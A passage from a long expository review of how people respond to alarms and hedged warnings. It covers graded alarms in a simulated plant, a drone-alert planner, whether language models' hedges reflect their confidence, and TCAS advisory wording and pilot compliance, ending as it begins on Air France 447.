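When the first real vehicle approached, one group had received only a false alert and the other had no experience of the system. The gap of almost seven seconds therefore shows the effect of a false first alert compared with no experience. By the last alert, both groups had received one true and one false alert, and the order no longer made a significant difference. Drivers also moved over sooner for a spoken alert than for the same message on the dashboard, with average delays of 3.37 and 5.41 seconds.

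Participants lost trust in this study's alerts even though the alerts were firm and explicit. A system that hedges its doubtful warnings might avoid this loss, because "an emergency vehicle may be approaching" is not wrong when none arrives.

### Alarms that distinguish "possibly" from "certainly"

A likelihood alarm has several levels that show how probable the problem is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed it in 1988 as an alternative to alarms that are either on or off. Unlike the levels of aviation alarms, its levels express degrees of certainty, so the lower levels are the closest an alarm comes to a hedge.

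*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) reports an experiment with a graded alarm whose lower level was worded as a hedge. Sixty participants ran a simulated chemical plant in which an automatic system tested a container every eight seconds. The ordinary alarm indicated a fault with a red light and the text "molecular weight is too high". The graded alarm kept the red light for strong evidence and used an amber light for weaker evidence, with the text "molecular weight is possibly too high". Participants could repair the container or let it pass.

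They also had to order chemicals by subtracting one number from another under time pressure. Each correct order earned 1.5 points, and each wrong decision about a container, either repairing a good one or passing a faulty one, lost 2 points. In a practice session, participants received feedback on their errors and could learn how reliable the signals were. In the main session of 100 containers, both systems gave an alert for 68, of which about 29 were faulty. The table shows what participants did when they had no way to check an alert.

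| Signal | Containers | Share that were faulty | Share participants repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarm: "too high" | 68 | 43% | about 70% |
| Graded alarm, red: "too high" | 16 | 88% | 99% |
| Graded alarm, amber: "possibly too high" | 52 | 29% | 31% |

Participants with the graded alarm made fewer wrong decisions about containers, completed more orders and trusted their system more. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that people don't count a "possibly" warning as an error when there is no fault, because it wasn't a definite report of one. Hedging doubtful cases seems to have kept the plain alarm credible, and participants almost always obeyed it.

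But about 15 of the 29 detected faults produced only a hedged warning, and participants ignored more than two thirds of hedged warnings. Wiczorek and Manzey write that the graded alarm reduced both missed faults and needless repairs, but the response rates in the table support only the reduction in needless repairs. Participants had no other evidence about a container, so they must have ignored real and false warnings at about the same rate. On that basis, they would have let about 9 detected faults pass with the ordinary alarm and 10 or 11 with the graded one. Needless repairs would have fallen from about 27 to about 13.

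Two further groups could click a button to see the raw data, a picture with 15 marks for a good container and 16 for a faulty one. Participants with the graded alarm now treated the hedge differently, checking the picture after 92% of the "possibly" warnings and repairing the container without checking after only 1%. After plain red alarms, they repaired the container at once in 63% of cases and checked first in the other 37%. Wrong decisions fell sharply with both systems and no longer differed between them, though participants with the graded alarm still completed more orders.

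People therefore went from mostly ignoring a hedged warning to almost always following it up once they had an easy way to resolve the doubt. The button was an unusually good way to check because it took little effort and removed all uncertainty. An operator who has to walk to the pump or interpret a trend in three sensors might check much less often.

### Adding a third level

A second experiment, reported in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014), tested whether finer distinctions would help. The researchers gave 44 students the same plant with one, two or three levels of alert and no way to check whether an alert was right. The three-level system split the hedged level into "probably too high", which was right half the time, and "potentially too high", which was right only 18% of the time. Participants were told these figures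 before the main session.

Participants responded to all 16 plain alarms, 12 of the 18 "probably" warnings and 1 of the 34 "potentially" warnings. In effect, they treated the weakest warning like the green light. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the response rates and the share of real faults at each level.

| | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts answered, out of 68 | 38 | 28 | 29 |
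| Needless repairs | about 22 | about 11 | about 9 |
| Detected faults left unrepaired | about 13 | about 12 | about 9 |

Each added alarm level reduced the total number of wrong decisions. Wiczorek and colleagues found that the improvement came from fewer needless repairs, and that the systems did not differ significantly in missed faults, which matter more for safety.

The scoring in these experiments made dismissing hedged warnings the right choice. A missed fault and a needless repair each lost two points, so repairing was the better choice only if the container was more likely than not to be faulty. At an 18% or 29% chance of a fault, it wasn't. If a missed fault had lost 50 times as many points as a needless repair, even the weakest warning would have justified a repair. The experiments didn't vary the penalties, so they can't show whether people would then have acted on a warning that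 said "potentially".

The researchers also saw a simpler explanation for the benefit of the third level. If people ignore the lowest warning, a system without it might work as well. They later tested this with 60 students, some of whom had a single alarm that appeared only when the evidence was strong enough for "probably". These participants responded to nearly every alarm and missed fewer faults than the users of any other system, even though their system did not signal the cases with the weakest evidence. Removing the least certain warnings made the remaining ones more credible, which more than made up for the cases that were no longer signalled.

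This result also depends on participants having no way to check. A weak warning has some value if it prompts a quick look, but if people can only obey or ignore it, they may learn to ignore it. The researchers doubted that many designers would accept an alarm that deliberately leaves out some detectable faults, since designers could be held responsible if one of those faults caused harm. The same concern gives designers a reason to keep a hedged warning even if nobody acts on it.

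Grading alarms showed no benefit in some experiments. In a doctoral dissertation with four experiments on alerts about nearby air traffic, Colcombe found that frequent false alarms made people worse at tracking a target and at a memory task, and that grading the alerts by likelihood did not offset this. Wiczorek and Manzey object that the levels in the related study by Wickens and Colcombe indicated the distance between aircraft, which is closer to a measure of urgency than of probability. They also note that the original study by Sorkin and colleagues, which found an advantage only under a high workload, had just four participants.

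### Students and trained operators

Most of the people who rated these sounds and words, or worked in the simulated plant, had no training in a real control room. Their ratings show how urgent a signal seems to someone who doesn't know what it means. An experienced pilot or nurse knows which fault a familiar alarm stands for, and that knowledge could matter more than the pitch, so they might respond quickly to a soft tone and ignore a shrill one.

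However, trained staff often fail to recognise alarms. *Re-Sounding Alarms* cites studies in which nurses identified 39% of alarm sounds and anaesthesiologists 33%. In another study, only 2 of 14 nurses could identify every alarm in a standard set, whose melodies share a rhythm and a starting note. Staff who can't tell which alarm they are hearing may have to rely mostly on how urgent it sounds, so the laboratory ratings could be more relevant to them than their training suggests.

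Alarm sounds can mislead listeners about how urgent a problem is. Finley and Cohen (1991) asked practising anaesthetists to rate the urgency of operating-room alarms and found no significant correlation between these ratings and senior anaesthetists' judgments of how urgent the underlying problems were. A later test of five alarms with pilots had a similar result. Both studies show that alarms on equipment professionals used were poorly matched to the urgency of the problems, but urgency ratings don't show whether anyone would have responded too late.

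The response rates from the simulated plant are harder to apply to professionals than the ratings are. Faults affected 30% of the containers, a far higher rate than in most safety-critical work, because the researchers needed enough of them in a session of about 15 minutes. A control-room operator may go months without a real emergency, and hospital staff dismiss far more alerts than a short experiment can reproduce. In the experiment with three levels, a missed fault cost the participant only four cents, whereas an operator who ignores a "possibly" warning may have to explain it to an accident inquiry. Professionals might therefore respond to more of the weak warnings, unless a long run of false ones has already convinced them that ignoring one will have no consequences.

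## Experiments in which the speaker is a machine

The alarm in the simulated chemical plant had only a few fixed phrases, but newer assistants can word each message for the person who will hear it. They can save time by leaving out what that person already knows. This works only if people fill in what a machine leaves out as they would with a colleague.

### Four drones and a few seconds to speak

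Das and colleagues tested whether they do. Participants watched a grid of 24 changing numbers, which gave the battery level, altitude, wind speed, rotor status, distance and no-fly-zone status of four delivery drones. In each scene, which lasted about 17 seconds, three or four numbers crossed a danger threshold, and participants had to click each one after it did. Nothing flashed or changed colour, so they could find a problem only by reading the number or understanding a spoken alert.

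A briefing before each scene described some of the problems to come. The briefings covered 26 of 35 problems in ten scenes and 10 of 35 in the other ten. Each participant worked through all twenty scenes with one of two assistants. The plain assistant announced problems in full ("drone 3, battery low"), in the order they arose, and beeped when it had no time for another full alert. The other, called the planner, could shorten an alert to "battery low" or "drone 1" if its model of the listener indicated that the listener could supply the rest.

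A full alert took three of the seven time steps in a scene, a shortened one took two and a beep took one. In one scene, four problems arose at once, and the briefing had covered all of them except drone 2's battery. The plain assistant announced drone 1's altitude and drone 2's battery, then beeped. The planner announced drone 2's battery in full, then said only "altitude" and "wind speed". Both used all seven steps, but the planner covered three problems instead of two.

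| | Planner (58 people) | Plain assistant (56 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems detected, all scenes | 85.8% | 78.5% |
| Problems detected, well-briefed scenes | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Problems detected, poorly briefed scenes | 86.0% | 74.5% |
| Unbriefed problems that the assistant announced | 94.1% | 38.3% |
| Late problems detected | 89.5% | 47.3% |

Participants understood most of the shortened alerts. Their first click afterwards was correct 92.7% of the time, compared with 29% for a listener who had only the literal words. By the end of the scene, they had resolved 95.3% of the shortened alerts and 97.9% of the full ones. They also reached the right number about half a second sooner after the start of a shortened alert than after the start of a full one, since working out the missing part took some time, but less than the assistant would have needed to say it.

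Participants' first clicks depended on where they expected trouble, not only on which numbers looked bad. Before each scene, they had marked every number "no", "maybe" or "yes" for whether they expected trouble there. Among the numbers an alert could refer to, each step up this scale raised by 58% the odds that they clicked that number first, even after adjusting for the value on the screen.

The scoring behind the 95.3% figure was lenient in one respect, because an alert that applied to several problems counted as resolved once a participant clicked on any of them. When "battery low" applied to two drones, for instance, a participant could miss one without lowering the score. Participants found both problems after 70% of such alerts.

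### How the planner decides what to leave out

The planner comes from *Planning Ahead with RSA* (Das, Duff and colleagues, 2026), which extends the Rational Speech Act model from a single utterance to a series of alerts about a changing situation. For each possible alert, the planner predicts which problem the listener will think of, and from that how much attention each number will get. It then updates its estimate of what the listener believes:

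*b*ₜ = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *b*ₜ₋₁

Here *b* is the probability the listener gives to a number's true value, and *a* is the attention the number receives, from 0 to 1. The listener learns the true value with full attention and keeps the old belief with none.

Suppose that drone 3's battery is low and that attention follows the listener's guess about which drone is meant. An unbriefed listener who hears "battery low" is equally likely to think of any of the four drones, so *a* is 0.25. If this listener's belief in the true value started at 0.2, it rises to 0.4. A briefed listener might start at 0.6 and think of drone 3 with probability 0.9, which raises the belief to 0.96. Adding "drone 3" would bring both beliefs to 1. The unbriefed listener's belief would rise by 0.6, but the briefed listener's would rise by only 0.04, so with a briefed listener the extra time step is probably better used on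 another problem.

For each sequence of alerts that fits into the scene, the planner adds up these beliefs for all the numbers in danger at each time step. It chooses the sequence with the highest total. In 800 simulated trials, it did better than versions that couldn't look ahead or that ignored what the user knew. Modelling the user's knowledge helped most when the simulated user already knew a lot.

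With human listeners, the planner's advantage over the plain assistant was largest after a poor briefing. The researchers had predicted a larger advantage after a good briefing, but the difference in detection there was small enough to be due to chance.

### Where the improvement came from

In the published alert schedules, 17 of the planner's 23 spoken alerts in the poorly briefed scenes named both the drone and the problem. The planner improved detection by 11.5 percentage points in those scenes, but by only 3.3 points in the well-briefed scenes, where it shortened 15 of its 26 alerts. More of the benefit therefore probably came from choosing problems that the briefing had left out than from the short wording. A plain assistant that skipped the briefed problems and announced the others in full might have done nearly as well.

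Das and colleagues acknowledge that the two assistants differed in what they announced, when and how fully, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the wording. It does show that shortened wording did little harm, at least when the system was right about what the listener knew. The researchers ensured this by writing the briefings themselves, and participants remembered them in about nine out of ten trials. A system in a real control room would have to guess what an operator had noticed or forgotten, and a wrong guess could send the operator to the wrong drone.

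Participants found the planner helpful in more scenes (92.9% against 83.8%) and did not rate the task as more demanding, but one complained that a partial answer "slowed me down". The planner did not give people a better understanding of the scene once it was over. This matters for an overseer who has to brief the next shift and needs to remember what went wrong, but it matters little if the only task is to click in time.

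### A missing location is easier to supply than a missing urgency

Every alert in the drone task meant that some number had become critical and needed a click. The planner's calculation gives each critical number the same weight. A participant who heard "battery low" had to work out which drone was meant, but never whether the problem was serious or could wait. *Planning Ahead with RSA* suggests replacing the single critical category with several levels of urgency, to distinguish a slowly draining battery from a sudden rotor failure.

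Participants could manage without being told the location because there were only four drones, the briefing often gave the answer, and anyone who looked at the wrong battery could see that its level was normal and try another. Operators have no such help in judging how urgent a hedged warning is. An operator who reads "may be slightly outside its usual range" and decides to wait until tomorrow might see nothing on the screen to correct the mistake until the pump fails.

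In principle, a briefing could convey urgency that a warning leaves out. If a crew is told before a flight that any fuel imbalance on this aircraft probably means a leak, even a mild advisory might be enough. But the planner would then need to model how serious the listener expects each fault to be, as well as where the listener expects it.

### The same message from ChatGPT

People may also interpret a message differently just because a machine sent it. Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024), in *Capable but not cooperative?*, tested this with a game in which a speaker had to identify one of three objects using only one of the words "red", "green", "circle" or "triangle". In one round, the listener saw a red square, a red circle and a third object, and received the word "red". As in the earlier example with the blue square, a careful listener should favour the red square, because the speaker could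 have said "circle" to identify the circle but was not allowed to say "square".

The researchers told 40 people that ChatGPT had chosen the words. Participants divided 100 points among the objects according to how likely ChatGPT was to have meant each one, and later explained their reasoning. The table compares them with participants in an earlier experiment by Mayn and Demberg, who believed the speaker was an adult or a four-year-old.

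| Supposed speaker | Average points for the intended object | Participants who explained the inference correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 70.8 | 17 of 40 |
| ChatGPT | 60.4 | 11 of 40 |
| Four-year-old | 56.8 | 6 of 40 |

A listener who only matched words to objects would give each of the two red ones 50 points. The basic Rational Speech Act model, with *α* = 1 and no costs, would give the square 75 points. Participants who thought they were hearing from ChatGPT moved only half as far from an even split as those who thought they were hearing from an adult. The comparison would be stronger if the researchers had randomly assigned people to all three speakers in one experiment.

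Participants generally thought ChatGPT was capable of choosing well. When the researchers explained the trick and asked how likely it was that ChatGPT could manage it, the average answer was 4.05 out of 5. Most of those who gave the top rating had earlier interpreted its messages literally. Mayn and colleagues offer two explanations. Some participants may not have noticed the trick until the questionnaire described it. Others may have believed that ChatGPT could choose the most helpful word but doubted that it would.

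If people apply the same doubt to warnings, the effect depends on the kind of warning. The inference from "there may be a problem" to "there is no emergency" relies on the sender choosing the strongest words that fit. Someone who doesn't expect a machine to choose words this way has less reason to make that inference, so a hedge is safer. But an indirect warning such as "The backup folder is empty" works only if the reader asks why the machine displayed it. A reader who takes it literally will learn that the folder is empty but miss the warning.

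Studies of brain activity have found similar results. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) cites an experiment in which a pun produced a smaller brain response when people believed it came from an artificial partner. They may have looked less hard for a second meaning, though a brain response doesn't show what someone would do about a warning.

People's expectations of machines also change over time. In older experiments on instructions such as "Give me the book on the right", many participants took "right" to mean the computer's right. Loy and Demberg found in 2023 that people expected a modern computer to adapt to them more than an old one would. How designers present a system could matter too. *Implicature in Interaction* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) cites work in which people judged an agent's indirect cues differently depending on whether it was described as autonomous or as a tool.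 A result about ChatGPT from 2024 may therefore not hold for a current assistant, or for a monitoring system that nobody thinks of as a conversation partner.

### Why the two experiments differ

Das and colleagues attribute the difference to how they introduced the machine. They told participants that the assistant was there to help them, and that a fictional "Mission Control" had given the participant and the assistant the same briefing. In the word game, by contrast, ChatGPT was only the source of some messages. An experiment by Peña and colleagues supports this explanation. Their participants took less account of a computer's viewpoint than of a person's, but the difference disappeared when the researchers presented the computer as a partner with a shared goal.

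Another possibility is that the drone task didn't require participants to think about the speaker. Someone who has just read that drone 3's battery will fail, and then hears "battery low", will probably look at drone 3 even if the words come from a random recording. In the word game, memory doesn't help, and the listener has to consider which other words the speaker could have sent. Participants in the drone task also didn't need an especially high opinion of their partner, since they rated the planner no more competent or trustworthy than the plain assistant.

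The two explanations lead to different advice. If the shared briefing made participants treat the assistant as a partner, a good introduction to a monitoring system might also help people interpret its hedges. If participants were only remembering facts, an introduction would do little to help people interpret a word like "may", whose meaning depends on what else the system could have displayed. Telling half of the participants that the same drone alerts came from a human colleague would help decide between the two explanations.

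### How hedged answers change what people do

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges from language models more directly in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*. They gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When an answer began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants were less confident in the system and agreed with it less often. Their own answers became more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer of the system's mistakes. An impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

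People respond to a machine's hedges, and they respond more when the hedge is in the first person. Whether that is good depends on the consequences of disagreeing with the system. Rejecting a correct answer in a quiz is about as bad as accepting a wrong one, but with a warning about a pump, one error is far worse than the other. A hedge that makes people more accurate on average could therefore still make them less safe.

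Leaving out the hedge causes the opposite problem. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers matched each hedge to the model's internal level of confidence, people's confidence came closer to the model's, and they could better tell right answers from wrong ones.

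### Do models' hedges track their confidence?

Without that kind of control, a model's choice of hedge may convey much less. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, examined 13 language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They did not require the models to use hedges as people do. If a model consistently used "perhaps" only when it was nearly certain, its users could still learn what the word meant.

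To estimate how confident a model was in a sentence, Liu and Cohan had it answer the same question several more times and used another model to check how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. If 5 out of 20 did, the confidence would be 0.75. They then averaged the confidence of the sentences containing a given hedge to get the typical confidence behind that hedge for each model and set of questions.

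These averages predicted confidence fairly well on new questions of the same kind, but not on other kinds. For GPT-5, the average for a hedge differed from the confidence of individual sentences by 0.11 within the same set of questions and by 0.26 in a different set, partly because the same hedge tended to express more confidence when the questions were easier. "Probably" may therefore express more confidence in a report on a familiar fault than in a report on an unusual one.

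The hedges also differed little from one another. For GPT-5, the standard deviation of the hedges' averages within a set of questions was about 16% of their mean. If the mean were 0.8, a typical hedge would be about 0.13 above or below it. Most models' hedges ranked in a similar order from one set of questions to the next, but largely because the ranking included sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan removed those sentences, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, one of the larger open models, though it barely changed for a much smaller version.

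An overseer can therefore learn more from whether a model hedges than from which hedge it uses. The difference between "the seal has failed" and "the seal may have failed" may be real, but an overseer would be unwise to send a repair crew for "probably" and not for "possibly". Counting how often a system's hedged messages turn out to be urgent, as suggested earlier, is still useful, but a count made for pumps may not apply to power supplies, even if the software is the same.

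In earlier work, telling a model in its prompt that it had good insight into its own uncertainty brought its hedges closer to human usage. When Liu and Cohan tried that prompt on four models, the hedges of all four became harder to tell apart by confidence.

The study's measure counts a model as confident even if it makes the same mistake every time, and the tasks were short-answer questions, not reports on equipment. The most important limitation for warnings is that the study examined only confidence, not severity. A model whose hedges expressed its confidence perfectly could still use the same "may" for a burst pipe and a loose label.

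### Polite machines and urgent requests

Some experiments have varied a machine's politeness instead of its certainty. In *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems* (Parasuraman and Miller, 2004), people diagnosed engine faults in a flight simulation with help from an automated adviser. A polite version waited for a suitable moment, while a rude one interrupted and pressed for an answer. People diagnosed faults better with the polite version, and the benefit was large enough to make up for lower reliability.

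Politeness in that experiment meant patience and timing, not softened wording, so the result doesn't support writing "it might be worth a look". It suggests that an insistent machine can hinder someone who is already working on the problem. Insistence may be more useful when a person isn't yet paying attention to the danger. Automated cars sometimes ask a driver to take back control at short notice, and Wong, Brumby and colleagues (2019) recommend an assertive voice in *Voices in Self-Driving Cars Should Be Assertive to More Quickly Grab a Distracted Driver's Attention*. An assertive tone suits a request with one obvious response, but it doesn't help a listener judge whether an uncertain problem needs any response.

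*Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised study from Oxford in which 1,298 members of the public read medical scenarios. Participants had to name the likely conditions and decide what care to seek, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some consulted one of three language models, while a control group used whatever source they liked.

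When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who consulted the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right level of care in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure.

Some of the loss occurred before the models gave any advice, because people left out symptoms that mattered. The models on their own were also wrong about the level of care nearly half the time, so some participants may have correctly understood bad advice. The study wasn't designed to compare cautious and blunt wording, so it can't show how many people read "you may want to see a doctor soon" as permission to wait. But people choosing between calling an ambulance and resting overnight have to judge urgency, and participants did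 this no better when they could discuss their case with a model.

### Hedges about dangers that differ in urgency

None of these experiments varied how urgent a danger was while keeping a machine's hedged warning the same. The "possibly too high" alerts in the simulated chemical plant came close, but every fault there had equally serious consequences. The drone task put people under time pressure, but it used no hedges and every problem was equally critical. The quiz questions did include hedges, but people had no deadline for answering them.

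The drone task would need only a few changes to fill this gap. Some faults could bring a drone down within five seconds and others within a minute, and losing a drone would be far worse than a needless click. The assistant would announce both kinds of fault with "drone 3's battery may be low", and participants would have to decide which alerts to check first. Some participants would hear a version that added the time left, and others would hear one that left out the "may".

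If people handled the fast faults equally well with and without the hedge, the hedge would be harmless, and designers could use it to express honest doubt. If they handled them well only when told how much time was left, designers should add the deadline and could keep the hedge. The worst result would be for people to put off hedged alerts even when told they had five seconds, because the word "may" would then be leading them to disregard the information they most needed.

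## Records of warnings in service: aircraft, hospitals and AI agents

The experiments don't show how trained people respond to weak warnings when the danger is real. Airlines and hospitals have some evidence on this, because their equipment gives many warnings and often logs what people did next. The wording of those warnings was not randomly assigned, so differences in response can have causes other than the wording. Designers did, however, change the spoken phrase in one aircraft warning twice, and pilots' responses to it are unusually well documented.

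### From "reduce" to "adjust" to "level off"

TCAS II warns airline pilots of a possible collision with another aircraft. It tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders and estimates the time until each one is closest. When that time drops below a threshold, a voice gives the pilots a command, called a *resolution advisory*, to change or limit their climb or descent, and a cockpit display shows which vertical speeds are safe. The threshold is typically 25 to 30 seconds, according to Chludzinski (2009), *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1*.

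One group of these advisories tells pilots who are climbing or descending too fast to slow down. Rosenkrans (2011), in *Appreciating Value*, reproduces the FAA's list of the phrases that three versions of the software used:

| Situation | Version 6.04a | Version 7.0 | Version 7.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing too fast | "Reduce climb, reduce climb" | "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" | "Level off, level off" |
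| Descending too fast | "Reduce descent, reduce descent" | "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" | "Level off, level off" |
| An earlier command is no longer needed in full | "Monitor vertical speed" | "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" | "Level off, level off" |

Version 7.0, which Europe has required since 2000, therefore replaced the older software's three phrases with one. "Adjust" always meant "reduce", but the word could equally mean "increase". Pilots had to read the display to find out whether to reduce their vertical speed to 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 feet per minute.

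Some pilots did the opposite of what this advisory required and increased their vertical speed. IFALPA's *TCAS version 7.1* (2012), a bulletin from the international pilots' federation, reports that monitoring found as many as 23 such cases a year. The advisory was also the most common, making up as much as two thirds of the total. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a briefing from the European air traffic organisation, gives the example of an aircraft climbing at 2,500 feet per minute. The advisory required the pilots to slow their climb to 1,000 feet per minute, but they increased it to 4,500. The aircraft above them then received a "climb" command, and the two came within 350 feet of each other.

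These pilots recognised the urgency of the warning and acted on it, but in the wrong direction. "Adjust vertical speed" was an underspecified alert, like "battery low" in the drone experiment, but a wrong guess was much harder to correct because the pilot was already flying towards the other aircraft.

The European regulator blamed the combination of wording and display. EASA's *Misinterpretation of ACAS Resolution Advisory (RA) Aural Annunciation Messages* (2009) told pilots that "adjust" always requires a reduction in vertical speed and that they should always check the display. It also explained that "monitor vertical speed" typically requires no change, while "maintain vertical speed, maintain" requires pilots to keep climbing or descending. All three commands include the words "vertical speed", so a pilot who caught only those words could have heard any of them. The bulletin was not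 mandatory, and it advised airlines to consider version 7.1 once that version was available.

Even pilots who obeyed "adjust" correctly could set off a new advisory in another aircraft. An aircraft that slowed its climb or descent to 500 feet per minute, as the display required, was still changing altitude, and some crews followed the display past the altitude at which air traffic control had told them to level off.

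Version 7.1 dealt with both problems by always requiring a vertical speed of zero. Europe made this version compulsory on new aircraft from March 2012 and on older ones by December 2015. IFALPA considered "level off" intuitive because pilots perform that manoeuvre on every flight. But the designers changed the manoeuvre as well as the words, since "adjust" could have required any of four speeds. If pilots made fewer errors afterwards, the simpler task might be part of the reason.

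The last row of the table is an exception because only the phrase changed. Version 7.0 already required level flight when an earlier command was no longer needed in full. Comparing responses to those advisories before and after the upgrade would nearly isolate the effect of the wording.

### Eight million encounters without a misreading

Before the upgrade, Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at MIT, tested the new software for the FAA on about 8.4 million simulated encounters between two aircraft. The simulation timed the aircraft's manoeuvres to create the worst situations for the software. Chludzinski counted a failure whenever the aircraft passed less than 100 feet apart vertically.

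The change from "adjust" to "level off" prevented 60 failures and caused 17 new ones. When the other aircraft had no TCAS, the change prevented 20 and caused 13. When both aircraft had TCAS but one pilot ignored it, the change prevented 40 and caused 4, and it caused none when both pilots obeyed.

These results do not measure how well people understand the words, because each simulated pilot either followed an advisory perfectly or ignored it. The benefit came from the manoeuvre. A command to level off is stronger than a command to slow a climb or descent, so the software could detect sooner that a pilot was not responding and reverse the other aircraft's command in time. The simulation probably understates the benefit for real pilots, since it left out the manoeuvres in the wrong direction that had prompted the change.

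Version 7.1 also improved the rules for reversing a command. The new version prevented 871 failures in encounters where one pilot ignored the advisory or one aircraft had no TCAS, and the "level off" change accounted for only about 7% of them. A fall in near-collisions after 2012 would therefore be weak evidence that the phrase helped.

### When "opposite" meant "late"

Wrong-direction responses may already have been uncommon in the United States before the new phrase was widespread. Rosenkrans quotes a February 2011 FAA report that describes them as "now rarely reported" and attributes this to better software and training. Version 7.1 was only beginning to enter service then.

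The best later evidence comes from radar. When an aircraft receives a resolution advisory, its transponder can send the details to the ground, where investigators can compare them with the aircraft's movements. In *What's going on up there?* (2021), Drozdowski and Michalski of EUROCONTROL analysed a year of such data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours, and found one advisory for every 6,567 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one about every eight years, and so would have little chance to learn from experience what an unclear phrase means.

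If correct, their results meant that the new phrase had failed badly. Pilots had followed only 38% of advisories and had flown about 40% of the "level off" advisories in the opposite direction. The article explained this as increasing the vertical speed when they should have reduced it. The international federations of pilots and air traffic controllers sent their members a reminder, IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, which repeated that pilots had manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34% of all cases.

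Most of those pilots were only slow to level off. The analysis checked each aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory, and an aircraft that was still climbing when it should have been level could count as "opposite" even if its climb was slowing. Aircraft were typically climbing or descending at more than 2,100 feet per minute when a "level off" advisory began. International standards allow a pilot five seconds to react and then assume an acceleration of a quarter of gravity, which changes the vertical speed by about 480 feet per minute every second. After eight seconds, a pilot who followed those standards from a climb of 2,100 feet per minute would have slowed the climb by about 1,450 feet per minute and would still be climbing at about 650.

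*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) added a second method, which allows for reaction time and the limits on acceleration and counts a response as opposite only if the vertical speed changed in the wrong direction. The table shows the results of both methods for the same 759 "level off" advisories, using the report's counts after eight seconds.

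| Response | Vertical speed only | Allowing for reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 324 | 476 |
| Too weak, or no response | 83 | 245 |
| Opposite | 315 | 1 |
| Excessive | 37 | 37 |

One wrong-direction response in 759 is encouraging for "level off". It is consistent with pilots no longer misreading the direction, but it can't prove that the new phrase is the reason. The earlier figure of 23 a year came from a different kind of monitoring, and there is no matching count of the "adjust" advisories pilots received. The radar method also ignores changes of less than 300 feet per minute as possible measurement error, so it could miss a small move in the wrong direction.

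The episode also shows that official records can mislead. Specialists chose the label "opposite", and both they and the federations read it as describing what the pilots had tried to do. Analysts have since calculated several compliance rates from the same data. The method that allows for reaction time gives about 55% for all advisories, while *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, in Airbus's Safety First, quotes 58.7% from an earlier edition.

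### A clear command can still seem routine

The remaining problem with "level off" is that many pilots respond weakly or late. Of the 759 responses, 214 were in the right direction but too weak after eight seconds, and another 31 aircraft showed no measurable response. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common belief that pilots often wait to level off until they reach the altitude air traffic control assigned them. The EUROCONTROL briefing had told pilots to level off promptly wherever they were, without waiting for the assigned altitude.

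If that belief is correct, the new phrase may have helped pilots manoeuvre in the right direction without making them respond urgently enough. Levelling off is part of every flight, so pilots may carry out this familiar instruction at their usual pace. The radar study did not examine pilots' reasons, so this is only a possibility. Interviewing crews soon after an advisory would test it better than collecting more radar data.

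Pilots may also learn from experience that they can wait. TCAS predicts an aircraft's path from its current speed and doesn't account for the pilots' plan to stop climbing. Two aircraft heading for neighbouring altitudes, 1,000 feet apart, can therefore set off a "level off" advisory even when both crews are following their instructions. In a small sample of close encounters, the seven aircraft that the stricter method classed as "opposite" while climbing passed the other aircraft at an average vertical distance of 872 feet, compared with 615 feet for the six that followed the command. The pilots who responded late were mostly in situations that would have ended well anyway, and the delay did not make them safer. Such situations also make the cry-wolf effect hard to avoid.

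The commands "climb" and "descend" are as plain as "level off", but pilots followed them less often. By the method that allows for reaction time, pilots followed 30% of "climb" advisories and 34% of "descend" advisories. Among 22 aircraft in level flight whose pilots were told to climb, 15 showed no measurable response after eight seconds. Poor compliance was common at high altitude as well as low. Pilots may not follow an advisory because they can see the other aircraft and decide for themselves, but this should happen mostly at low altitude.

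Following these commands makes a larger difference to the distance between the aircraft. In close encounters with a "descend" advisory, the four aircraft that complied passed the other aircraft at an average distance of 407 feet. The twelve that responded too weakly averaged 295 feet, and the two that went the wrong way averaged 60 feet. The samples are tiny, but the order is what one would expect.

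The advisories that ease an earlier command offer a rough test of the change in wording alone, because both versions required level flight. In the radar data, 63 of the 138 crews who received one were still climbing or descending too fast after eight seconds, according to the stricter method. Some hadn't had time to stop. Of the 112 crews whose advisories lasted at least twelve seconds, 24 were still climbing or descending too fast at that point. Rosenkrans reports that in earlier data and simulator trials, pilots often did not notice that a command had weakened. Without the same counts for "adjust", nobody can tell whether "level off" helped them notice.

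### The stall warning on Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigators, ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls then raised the nose until the wings could no longer hold the aircraft up, a condition called a stall, which pilots correct by lowering the nose.

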